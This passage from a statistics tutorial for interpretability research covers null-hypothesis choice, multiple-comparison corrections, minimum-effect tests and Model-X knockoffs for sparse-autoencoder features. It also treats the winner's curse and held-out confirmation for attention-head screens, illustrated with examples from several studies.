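The paper also says that 20 randomised copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048, but this holds only for a single test. In a screen of 1,600 heads, Bonferroni would require at least 31,999 copies, each with its own complete screen. With 20 copies, BH at 0.05 could declare a head significant only if at least 1,524 heads had larger effects in the trained network than in all 20 copies. The largest-statistic method takes less computation. It compares each head with the largest effect of any head in each copy. A head that exceeds all 20 of those maxima has a p-value of 0.048,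 already corrected for the number of heads, under the hypothesis that the trained network is no different from the random ones.

Randomised weights are a less useful comparison for ablation effects than for probes. A random network has no systematic preference for Mary over John, so its heads have no consistent effect on the logit difference. Head W, which supports whatever a trained model already favours, would easily pass this comparison. The paper lists milder alternatives, such as randomising one block of layers at a time or using a checkpoint from partway through training. A partly trained model that can already do other language tasks would probably have some heads like W, so it provides a stricter comparison.

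### Comparison with random heads

Another option is to compare the selected heads with random heads from the same trained model. Kadir and Sonntag did this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text as input. They ran 12 versions of a search for heads that attend to the part of an image a question asks about, and kept the top 100 heads from each. For each set, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

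One test forced the selected heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid. The score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the right picture, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one. For 9 of the 12 selected sets, the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero, so a test against zero would have supported the claim that these heads steer the answer. But none of the 12 did significantly better than random sets of heads from the same layers. The highest score for a selected set was 0.17, while the random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set, whose score could have fallen anywhere in a range like this.

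Kadir and Sonntag got a different answer from a second test, in which they stopped the selected heads from attending to the image at all and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They subtracted the fall on an unrelated image, which had no useful information for the heads. Several sets scored higher than all 20 of their random sets, but with 20 random sets the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, well above Holm's strictest cutoff for 12 sets (0.05/12, or 0.004). The researchers then drew 250 random sets for two of the selected sets, which lowered the minimum to 1/251. Both scored higher than all 250 and had an adjusted p-value of 0.048. Their scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random ones, a much larger difference than that p-value suggests.

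*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) shows the risk of using too few draws. The study divided 2,000 examples into four groups and looked for clusters of heads that were active together within each group. The best group had an agreement score of 0.191. Ten random divisions of the same examples gave 0.085 on average and 0.151 at most. Random divisions were a sensible baseline because taking the best of four groups pushes the score above zero even when the division is arbitrary. The study reports the probability of a random score this high as 0.00, but ten draws cannot support a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. The observed score was 3 standard deviations above the random average, so more draws might well have confirmed the result.

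Most heads do little on any one task, so a set can score higher than random heads just because it contains generally important ones. Kadir and Sonntag tested for this with sets that should cause general damage, such as heads that mostly attend to text, whole layers, and random sets of up to 400 heads. Blocking these heads' access to the image gave scores of at most 0.025, compared with about 0.125 for the selected sets. This is much better evidence that the selected heads have a specific role than the comparison with random heads alone.

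Researchers can also test a circuit against random circuits in which each component keeps its number of connections. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity, used both shuffled labels and random networks in which every gene kept its number of links. A method that only favours well-connected genes could beat the shuffled labels but should not beat these networks.

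### Which claim does each null test?

The table lists the main comparisons, what a researcher can claim after rejecting each null hypothesis, and which explanation remains open.

| Null hypothesis | Claim supported by rejecting it | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The mean effect is zero | The head affects the output on prompts of this kind | It affects the output on every kind of prompt |
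| The effect is the same at irrelevant positions | The head's effect differs where the model makes the choice | A generic effect that depends on the model's confidence |
| The result is the same with shuffled labels | The measurement is related to the labels | The relation was already present in the input words |
| The result is the same with random weights | Training contributed to the result | Training produced a general skill, not one for this task |
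| The set does no better than random heads from the same layers | The set matters more than a typical set of its size | The set contains generally important heads |

In an ablation screen, shuffling labels may add nothing to a test of whether a head's mean effect is zero. If the task has two possible answers, swapping which one counts as right reverses the sign of the logit difference and of every head's effect on that item. Swapping them at random is therefore the same as testing for a mean of zero by randomly reversing signs. Shuffled labels are more useful for probes, where they show how well a classifier can do by fitting noise.

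The best null hypothesis is the most plausible explanation that would make the researcher's claim false. If the claim is that certain heads identify the recipient of a gift, the main alternative is that they raise the model's confidence in general. A good test would use similarly worded sentences that the model answers just as confidently without having to track who gave what to whom. Controls that use random weights or shuffled labels would not rule out this alternative.

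*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often treat as one. An estimate may be noisy, the chosen type of explanation may fit the network badly, several explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may differ from the one in the claim. Corrections and larger samples deal with noise. A well-chosen null hypothesis can expose many mismatches between measurement and claim, but it can't help researchers choose between heads such as U and V, either of which can perform the task alone.

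### Testing against a minimum effect

With enough prompts, even a tiny difference from any of these comparisons becomes significant. Suppose a head has a mean effect of 0.02 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. The head is equally unimportant however many prompts are used, but a Bonferroni-corrected screen of 1,600 heads would detect it less than 0.1% of the time with 100 prompts, 16% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

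A minimum-effect test replaces the hypothesis that the mean is zero with the hypothesis that it is no larger than δ, the smallest effect the researcher cares about. For positive effects the calculation is a one-sided t-test with δ subtracted from the mean:

t = (mean − δ) / standard error

The table applies this to the three heads measured on six items, with δ set at 0.36, a tenth of the intact model's logit difference. Both columns give one-sided p-values.

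| Head | Mean | Standard error | p against zero | p against 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.073 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.022 | below 0.001 | above 0.99 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.698 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Head B has a clear effect that is too small to matter, and only the second test excludes it. With more prompts, head B would be more likely to fail that test. Pande and colleagues used the same idea when they tested whether a head's attention score exceeded 3.

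The stricter claim needs more data, because the sample size now depends on the distance between the true effect and δ. For a head whose true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, the numbers for 80% power are:

| δ, in standard deviations | Items for one test | Items with Bonferroni over 1,600 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 147 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 261 |
| 0.3 | 155 | 587 |
| 0.4 | 619 | 2,347 |

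These figures use the normal approximation and a one-sided test, so the first row is slightly lower than in the earlier examples, which used two-sided tests.

The p-values from a minimum-effect test still need correction, and Bonferroni, Holm and BH all work with them. If every head is instead tested against zero and those with estimates below δ are then dropped, the correction limits false claims that an effect is nonzero, but not false claims that it exceeds δ. For example, if δ is 0.10, a head with an estimate of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.03 is 4 standard errors from zero and also above δ. But it is less than one standard error above δ, so its true effect could easily be 0.09.

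The clinical coding study shows how much the list depends on the threshold. Saha Roy set a noise level of 0.004 logits from the differences between two halves of the irrelevant positions. Only 289 heads had estimated effects above it, so at least 140 of the 429 significant positive heads fell below it. An effect of 0.004 logits changes the odds of a letter by 0.4%. Of the 289 heads, 92 accounted for 80% of the total effect.

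δ should reflect the effect size that matters for the claim, rather than the noise level, which indicates what a study can measure. The median preference for the chosen first letter was 6.02 logits. Five heads had estimated effects above a twentieth of that, and one of the five was above a tenth. Taylor and colleagues recommend that brain-imaging studies show results below the threshold in fainter colours. Plotting every head's effect would similarly let readers see which heads a different δ would include.

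A high threshold on each head's individual effect can also discard heads that matter in combination. In the coding study, a δ of 0.40 would have kept only the top three heads. Copying those three into another patient's text restored 0.16 of the original choice. Adding the next five, whose effects were between 0.21 and 0.39, raised this to 0.67.

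## How can false discoveries be controlled among thousands of sparse-autoencoder features?

Researchers can test the features of a sparse autoencoder with the same methods they use for attention heads. But there are far more features than heads, most features are inactive on any given prompt, and many are correlated with each other. The number of features is the smallest of these problems, since at d = 0.5 a Bonferroni-corrected screen of 131,072 features needs about 140 items, compared with 100 for 1,600 heads. Inactivity and correlation cause more trouble, and a stricter cutoff doesn't fix them.

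### Rare features

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used a Gemma 2 dictionary of 16,384 features, of which an average of 41 (0.25%) are active at each token. Their largest dictionary has 131,072 features, of which an average of 32 (0.024%) are active. If a researcher recorded only the last token of each of 1,000 prompts, the average feature would be active on 2.5 prompts in the smaller dictionary and 0.24 in the larger one. Recording every token gives each feature more chances to be active, but many features remain rare.

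If a feature is active on 1% of 1,000 prompts, or ten prompts, its t-statistic is at most 3.2 by the earlier formula for a head that acts on only some prompts. The Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features is about 4.7, so the feature would need to be active on 22 prompts to reach it.

| Share of prompts on which the feature is active | Active prompts in 1,000 | Highest possible t | Prompts needed to pass Bonferroni |
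|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10.5 | about 210 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.2 | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 | about 22,000 |

The last column gives the bare minimum.

Rare features cause the same difficulty in the many studies that look for features whose activity predicts a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and a feature is active on ten reviews, all of them positive. The two-sided p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. If all 16,384 features were unrelated to the label and each was active on ten reviews, about 32 of them would by chance be active only on positive reviews or only on negative ones. A researcher can collect more text that activates one chosen feature, but doing this for thousands of features is difficult.

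### Correlated features

Suppose one feature responds to insults and another to exclamation marks, and angry reviewers use both. The exclamation feature then predicts negative reviews, even if exclamation marks add no information once the insults are known. Testing each feature separately will flag both as discoveries. As with head W, no multiple-comparison correction removes the exclamation feature, because its correlation with the label is real.

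Testing features separately can also miss important ones. If two independent features are each active half the time, and a label is positive when exactly one of them is active and negative otherwise, the two features together determine the label even though neither predicts it alone.

Features appear to be strongly correlated. Guo and colleagues took the value of a model's internal vector along each selected feature's direction and measured how well the rest of the vector predicts it. By their approximate measure, the rest predicted at least 90% of the variation for 96% to 99% of the selected features, depending on the model.

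The usual way to separate the effects of correlated variables is to include them all in one regression. With many variables, however, the p-values can be badly wrong, and BH and the other corrections cannot fix them. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables. A variable with no effect had a p-value below 0.05 in about 17% of the simulations, and below 0.001 in at least 1.5%.

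### How Model-X knockoffs work

Candès and colleagues proposed Model-X knockoffs, a method that controls the false discovery rate without p-values. For each feature, the null hypothesis is that it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. The exclamation feature is null in this sense, although it predicts the label on its own.

The method compares each feature with a synthetic copy:

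1. Build a copy of every feature without looking at the labels. The copies must be such that exchanging any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the copies together.
3. Give each feature a score W, such as the absolute size of its coefficient minus the absolute size of its copy's coefficient.
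4. Use the negative scores to estimate how many of the high positive scores are false, and set the cutoff accordingly.

The exchange condition means that a copy has the same correlation with every other feature as its original does. Shuffling a feature's values would remove these correlations. A shuffled exclamation feature would have no correlation with insults, so the real feature could easily score higher just because it is correlated with them.

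The less a feature correlates with its own copy, the easier it is to tell them apart, but the other correlations limit how low this correlation can go. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.8, the simplest construction gives each copy a correlation of 0.6 with its original and 0.8 with the other feature.

If a feature is null, the data give no reason to prefer it to its copy, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues proved that, given the sizes of the scores, the signs of the null features' scores behave like independent coin tosses. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many null features have scores of t or more. For a target rate q, the cutoff is the smallest t among the absolute scores for which

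(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

Suppose 15 features have these scores:

0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.70, 0.61, 0.52, −0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33, 0.30, −0.22, 0.18, −0.12, −0.05

The table shows the calculation for several values of t, with a target of 0.2.

| t | Scores at or below −t | Scores at or above t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 11 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
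| 0.18 | 2 | 11 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| 0.22 | 2 | 10 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| **0.30** | **1** | **10** | **2/10 = 0.20** |
| 0.33 | 1 | 9 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The smallest t that meets the target is 0.30, so the procedure selects ten features. Because of the added 1, it always selects either no features or at least 1/q, where q is the target. That minimum is 5 features at a target of 0.2, 10 at 0.1 and 20 at 0.05. If only three features matter, a search at 0.1 will usually return nothing.

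The knockoff method works with any prediction model that treats features and their copies alike, and its guarantee holds for any relationship between features and label. Candès and colleagues also describe a test that gives each feature a valid p-value by redrawing that feature many times and refitting the model each time. In a simulation with 600 variables, this test had somewhat more power than knockoffs but took about three years of computing time, compared with six hours.

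### What the copies have to get right

The guarantee assumes that items are independent and that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Prompts from shared templates violate the first assumption. The second is harder to meet because a researcher normally has to estimate the distribution from the same activations.

Some errors in the estimate do little harm. Candès and colleagues simulated 1,500 normally distributed variables with 800 observations and built the copies from estimated covariances. An estimate that was off by nearly 50% performed almost as well as the true covariance. At almost 100% error, the method lost about a fifth of its power, but the false discovery rate stayed below the 10% target. The rate also stayed within its target on real genetic data with simulated disease outcomes, which let the researchers know which variants mattered. They call this evidence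 preliminary and give no proof for estimated distributions.

Strong correlation mainly reduces power. If the two features in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.8, each copy would have a correlation of 0.96 with its original, and the model could hardly distinguish the copy from the original. In the extreme case of exact duplicates, neither feature adds information once the other is known, so both count as null even if they determine the label completely.

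Candès and colleagues faced this problem in a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants. They grouped highly correlated variants and kept one from each group, which left 71,145. With the simplest construction, the copies would still have had an average correlation of 0.92 with their originals. They used a more elaborate one that lowered this to 0.43, and made twice as many discoveries as the original study of the same data. Each discovery applied to a group of variants, not a single one. Features that split one concept between them could be grouped the same way.

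### A knockoff search for sentiment features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The sparse autoencoder for layer 3 has 32,768 features, too many for a stable covariance estimate from 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the procedure selected the 129 features that scored at least 0.158. The threshold formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

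The reduction to 512 features ignores the labels, so it does not favour features that happen to fit them. But a discovery now means that a feature adds information about the labels beyond the other 511 features, not beyond the other 32,767. If the reduction drops a rare feature for insults and keeps one for exclamation marks, the exclamation feature counts as a true discovery because the insult feature that would have made it redundant is gone.

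Ranking by average activation also works against rare features. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on 6.5% of inputs, and its activation averaged 0.098 over all inputs and about 1.5 over those where it was active. A feature active on 1% of inputs would need to average 9.8 on those inputs to reach the same overall average. The search therefore avoids most of the difficulty with rare features by leaving them out, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss important ones.

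A more serious doubt is whether the guarantee holds when the copies are drawn from a normal distribution with an estimated covariance. Enkhbayar claims that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that it depends on this approximation. Real activations are never negative and are zero on many sentences. One selected feature is exactly zero on 94.8% of inputs, while a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the feature with its copy would therefore visibly change the data, even if their means and correlations matched.

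Null features may then no longer be equally likely to score above or below their copies, so the actual false discovery rate could be higher or lower than the target. If they scored higher 60% of the time, there would be 1.5 false positives for every negative score, and a 10% target would allow an actual rate of about 15%.

Enkhbayar constructed the copies in the simplest way, with one setting for all 512 features, which probably also reduced power. The most tightly correlated or least variable features limit that setting, so the copies of more variable features can be very close to their originals.

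A check on known null features could show how much these problems matter, but Enkhbayar reports no such check. Shuffling the labels would make every feature null, and a search with a target false discovery rate of 0.1 should then select something in at most 10% of shuffles. A more demanding check would keep the real activations and generate artificial labels from a few chosen features, as Candès and colleagues did with genetic data. Any other feature the search selected would then be a known false discovery. The copies are also random, and Enkhbayar reports results for only one random seed. Repeating the search with new copies would show how much the list of selected features changes.

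Enkhbayar's evidence is weak. The average scores of selected and rejected features differ by 1.79 standard deviations, but the procedure selected features for their high scores. If the scores were normally distributed noise, comparing the top quarter with the rest in the same way would give a difference of about 2.7. The other evidence is a classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to train it.

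Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but this treats every unselected feature as null, and the scores suggest that some of them do carry signal. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. If null features split evenly between positive and negative scores, they account for at most about 180 of the positive ones, so at least 150 features carry some signal. Enkhbayar interprets the strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but chance should produce such scores among the null features.

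### Features that predict and features that change the output

Even with perfect copies, the procedure would identify the 129 features as ones that help predict a human label. It doesn't use Pythia-70M's output. A false discovery rate of 10% limits the expected share of selected features that add nothing to the prediction, but any number of the 129 could have no effect on what the model writes. Enkhbayar agrees that the association need not be causal.

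Guo and colleagues give a simple example in which two internal quantities always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first shows a perfect relationship, yet changing the first alone has no effect on the output. They prove that it is impossible in general to settle such cases from records of activations and outputs, because two models can behave identically on every recorded prompt and still respond differently to an intervention.

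They tested how much this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Using 7,063 prompts, they scored each feature's importance for predicting the log-probability of the right answer, allowing for correlation between features, and then applied BH to select features. They used 1,755 other prompts to measure the effects of interventions.

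In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest predictive score changes this to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, and it is only an illustration.

For a broader comparison, they used the predictive evidence to estimate each feature's expected effect, by regressing the answer's log-probability on the strength of the feature's direction at the last token. They then compared the regression slope with the gradient, which measures the model's actual sensitivity to a small change in that direction. The gradient was typically only 3% to 5% of the slope. Among the selected features, the slope and gradient had opposite signs in 27 of the 141 cases where both differed significantly from zero.

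The gradient also predicted the results of ablating single features much better than the regression did. Among ablations that changed the output, it gave the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. This comparison disadvantages the regression, which uses only the last token and so predicts no change when the feature is inactive there, because Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. But regressions that averaged over all tokens still overstated the effects, and their signs disagreed with the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases.

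The choice of score also affected which features a researcher would select. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features per task and ablated each set on prompts that the gradient method had not used for selection. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or regression slope. In 23 of the 28, they also had larger effects than the sets chosen by the score that allows for correlation between features, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero. Some predictive methods may therefore find causally important features fairly well, though their scores do not show how large the effects are.

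To control the false discovery rate among features that change the output, a researcher has to test the effects of interventions. Ablating a feature that merely accompanies another doesn't change the output, so the exclamation feature would drop out if the model didn't use it. Rare features remain difficult to test, and averages can hide their effects. Suppose a feature's activation is 5 on one prompt in ten, where each unit of activation raises the logit difference by 0.4, and both numbers are zero on the other nine. Its mean effect is 5 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.2. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. The researcher therefore has to multiply activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging, and still needs enough active prompts for a test.

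## How can an effect found by searching be confirmed?

A screen produces a short list of heads or features with an estimated effect for each. These estimates are too large on average, because the researcher picked the components for having large estimates on one set of prompts. The usual remedy is to measure those components again on new prompts.

### Why the largest estimate is too large

If 1,600 independent heads have no effect, the largest estimate will still be about 3.4 standard errors above zero on average. With 50 items, that is about half a standard deviation of the per-item effects, even though the same head's expected effect on new prompts is zero.

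Real effects are also inflated, though by less. Each estimate is a true effect plus an error, and the head that comes first usually has both a large true effect and a lucky error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of systems that try several changes and keep the best-scoring one, gives a formula for it. Without an error common to all candidates, and with normally distributed effects and errors, the winner's average excess is:

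excess = (1 − r) × κ × standard deviation of the estimates

Here r is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true differences between heads, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal values as there are heads, about 3.37 for 1,600 heads. The table assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across heads, and that each head's effects have a standard deviation of 1 across items.

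| Items | r | Estimate for the top head | Its true effect | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

With more items, the estimate falls and the true effect of the winning head rises, because the screen picks a better head.

In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the largest bias with small samples, noisy measurements and nearly tied candidates. The estimate for a clear winner had little bias and was often most accurate when left uncorrected. So in the clinical coding study's ranking for similar codes, the clear leader needs little correction, but for the nearly tied fifth and sixth heads, the bias is larger relative to the gap between them.

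A cutoff can even make a harmful head look mildly helpful. If a head's true effect is one standard error below zero, its estimate will still be positive 16% of the time, and those positive estimates will be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. Adding up only the significant effects can also overstate their combined impact, as Lee and Shen showed in work on online experiments cited by *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments. Adding up the estimates of the top 40 heads has the same problem.

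### Testing heads on the prompts that selected them

If an effect is tested for significance on the same data used to select it, the p-value can be meaningless, which is a worse problem than an inflated estimate. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called using the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping".

A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, shows how selecting and testing on the same data can create a false difference. A simulated brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The analysis set the region's boundaries by looking for a stronger response to A than to D. Within those boundaries, the response to A appeared larger than the response to B, with p below 0.01, because the selection favoured places where noise raised the response to A but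 not places where noise raised the response to B. The false difference disappeared when the analysis used independent data to define the region. A researcher makes the same mistake by picking attention heads for their large effects on one task, then using the same prompts to show that those heads matter more for that task than for another.

Splitting components into groups can have this effect too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall change after a manipulation. If researchers group them by their activity beforehand, those that started low appear to become more active. The 20 heads with the largest effects before a model is retrained will likewise tend to show smaller effects on new prompts afterwards, even if the retraining changed nothing.

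### The "Bloom filter" heads

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes accepts an item outside it. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for attention heads that behave like this, attending strongly to an earlier copy of the current word and occasionally to a similar word.

Balogh scored the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 100 sentences that repeat a word, such as "doctor", and on matched sentences without the repeat. A head's selectivity was its average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by its average attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. Four heads had a selectivity above 3 and also met cutoffs for missed repeats and for attention to repeats.

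Balogh then compared the selectivity of these four heads with that of the other 140 and reported a p-value below 0.0001 from one test and below 0.0000001 from another. Both results follow from how Balogh chose the heads. Only four heads had a selectivity above 3, so the chosen heads had to be the top four. There are 17,178,876 ways to choose four heads from 144, so a rank test gives the top four a one-sided p-value of 1/17,178,876, or 0.00000006, even if the scores are random numbers. The other test drew 10,000 random groups of four, and none matched the selected group's average because no other group could.

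The four heads are unlikely to be noise, though. Their selectivity ranged from 51 to 146, while the fifth-highest head had 2.7. The selected and unselected heads differed by 12.5 standard deviations on average, while the top four of 144 normally distributed random numbers would differ from the rest by about 2.5. All four heads also easily passed a non-circular test, in which Balogh checked each head separately for more attention to repeated words than to unrepeated ones, with a Bonferroni correction for all 144 heads.

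Balogh measured the four heads again on 761 passages of natural text that had not been used to choose them. Their selectivity was lower than before, at 15 to 54, but other heads from the same layers averaged 0.6. This is much better evidence than the comparison with random groups.

One of the four, head 0 of layer 3, turned out not to be a repeat detector. Balogh gave the heads 200-token sequences that began with between 5 and 180 distinct tokens, followed by tokens that had not appeared before. A response to a new token counted as a false positive if more than a tenth of the head's attention went to the starting tokens. Head 0 gave false positives for every new token, even with only five distinct tokens at the start, and so did the ordinary heads used for comparison. Head 0 attends to earlier text in general, including repeated words. An earlier experiment had not revealed this because it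 increased the sequence length along with the number of distinct tokens.

Two heads in layer 0 never exceeded a false positive rate of 4%. The rate for the fourth head, in layer 1, rose from 63% with five distinct tokens to 100% with 50 or more. With 50 or more, that head no longer differed from the ordinary heads, so the evidence for it is weaker.

The misidentified head had passed the test on natural text with a selectivity of 15. Testing on new prompts confirmed that its score was high, but it took a different experiment to show that Balogh had initially misinterpreted the score.

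### A confirmation on new prompts

In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) kept selection and testing separate throughout. The task gives Qwen2.5-7B a list of pairs, such as A with red, B with blue and C with green, then repeats one of the letters. The model should continue with the matching colour. The output measure was the right colour's logit minus a kind of average of the two wrong colours' logits.

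Erramilli assigned prompts to separate banks before scoring them, and fixed each step before opening the next bank:

1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more they attend to the right colour than to the wrong ones.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 heads on a second bank.
3. Choose eight heads, with at most two from any layer, using the lower end of each head's bootstrap interval.
4. Ablate the eight together on 256 new prompts, and compare the result with ablating eight control heads.

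Ranking by the lower end of the interval penalises heads whose effects vary widely, such as head C. Controls are needed because ablating any eight heads may do some damage. Each selected head's control came from the same layer and shared its key and value weights. Erramilli picked controls with outputs of similar size but little attention to the right colour, without looking at their ablation effects.

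| Ablation | Selected heads | Control heads | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.454 | 0.170 | 3.284 | 3.053 to 3.520 |
| Zero | 4.080 | 0.528 | 3.552 | 3.306 to 3.801 |

The confirmation tested one group chosen beforehand, so it needed no correction for the 784 heads searched. The difference under mean ablation is about 28 standard errors from zero. A tenth of the prompts would have been enough to detect it, and the rest made the estimate more precise.

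The result supports the eight heads as a group, but any one of them could contribute nothing. The search could also have missed important heads, because it never ablated the 752 with lower attention scores. The claim covers only the 85% of generated prompts on which the model already preferred the right colour by a clear margin. On unfiltered prompts, the right colour was the model's top choice among all tokens only 24% of the time.

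### What confirmation costs

At d = 0.5 and 80% power, a Bonferroni-corrected test of eight heads needs about 51 items, compared with 100 for all 1,600. But the researcher also needs items to find the eight heads, and a small discovery sample can miss them.

Suppose eight of 1,600 heads have d = 0.5 and the rest have no effect. If the researcher uses 50 items for discovery and keeps the top eight heads, about five of them will be heads with an effect and three will not. Keeping the top 40 would include about seven of the eight. The table compares designs, using the normal approximation and treating heads as independent. A run is one head ablated on one item.

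| Design | Items | Runs | Chance of confirming a given real head |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrected screen of 1,600 heads | 100 | 160,000 | 80% |
| 50 items to choose 8 heads, 51 to confirm | 101 | 80,408 | 52% |
| 50 items to choose 40 heads, 67 to confirm | 117 | 82,680 | 72% |
| 50 items to choose 40 heads, 82 to confirm | 132 | 83,280 | 80% |

Splitting the items therefore saves computation but requires more items for the same power. When prompts are scarce, as with hospital records, a single corrected screen detects more effects. When a researcher can easily write more prompts, the last design matches the single screen's power with about half the runs. Its second stage also measures the 40 chosen heads without the winner's curse. ObserverBench saved further computation by choosing its 32 candidates from attention scores, which require no ablation. Its reference, discovery and head-selection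 banks together used 512 prompts, twice as many as the confirmation.

### From a confirmed effect to a role

After confirming on new prompts that a head matters, a researcher may want to claim that it has a particular function. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such claims in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, number comparison, number properties, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

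For each of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, Quirke ranked heads by how much ablating them damaged performance on that type, minus the largest damage to any other type, and took the top five. The five heads were cleanly selective in 13 combinations. In two others they also did considerable damage to other types, and in the remaining three they failed the criterion.

Each prompt type had only 25 prompts, and Quirke appears to have used the same ones to rank the heads and to measure the chosen sets. If so, the winner's curse would inflate the selectivity scores. Subtracting the largest of several noisy damage measurements lowers the scores, so the net bias is unclear. Quirke also found that the chosen sets were extreme compared with random sets, but this comparison is partly circular if it used the same prompts that were used to choose the sets.

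Several more specific claims about these heads failed.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Qwen head is specific to arithmetic | Ablate it and count lost correct answers | 9% lost in arithmetic, 10% in the worst-affected other type |
| The selected heads are special in carrying information about the task | Compare them with random heads from the same layers | Random heads separated the prompt types as well or better |
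| A Qwen head carries the instruction to add times | Copy its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer gained 1.209 in log-probability, but a control gained 1.338 |
| A Mistral head carries the choice between earlier and later dates | Copy its output into a prompt asking for the opposite | A gain of 0.001 |

The time-adding head had looked convincing because ablating it harmed answers about clock times, and restoring its usual output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. As a control, Quirke copied the head's output from another prompt that required the same operation as the target. If the head carried the operation, copying it from this prompt should have favoured the other prompt's answer less than copying from an addition prompt did. It favoured that answer slightly more, so the head probably carried general information about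 the other prompt.

Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations that involved a computation. None showed a clean transfer, but the test may be insensitive. In one check, adding a direction already known to represent a task raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is closer to what the head tests attempted. The results therefore leave the heads' claimed roles unproven, and Quirke does not conclude that the heads lack them.

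### Shrinking the estimates instead

The hierarchical models that Greenland and Hofman prefer to Bonferroni can reduce the winner's curse without setting prompts aside. Such a model treats the heads' true effects as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the heads, and pulls each estimate towards the common mean:

shrunk estimate = common mean + r × (estimate − common mean)

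r = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + squared standard error)

This r is the same as in the winner's-curse formula. In the earlier example with 50 items, r is 0.67, so the top head's estimate shrinks from 0.83 to 0.55, the top head's average true effect. Noisier estimates shrink more. If true effects had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, head C's estimate from six items would fall from 1.20 to 0.41 and head A's only from 1.00 to 0.98, so head A would then rank first.

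Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend hierarchical models instead of corrections. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals, while a hierarchical model moves the estimates closer together. One of their examples is a set of experiments on coaching for a school test in eight schools. The largest estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. Because the schools' results differed hardly more than chance would explain, the model reduced that estimate to 11 points.

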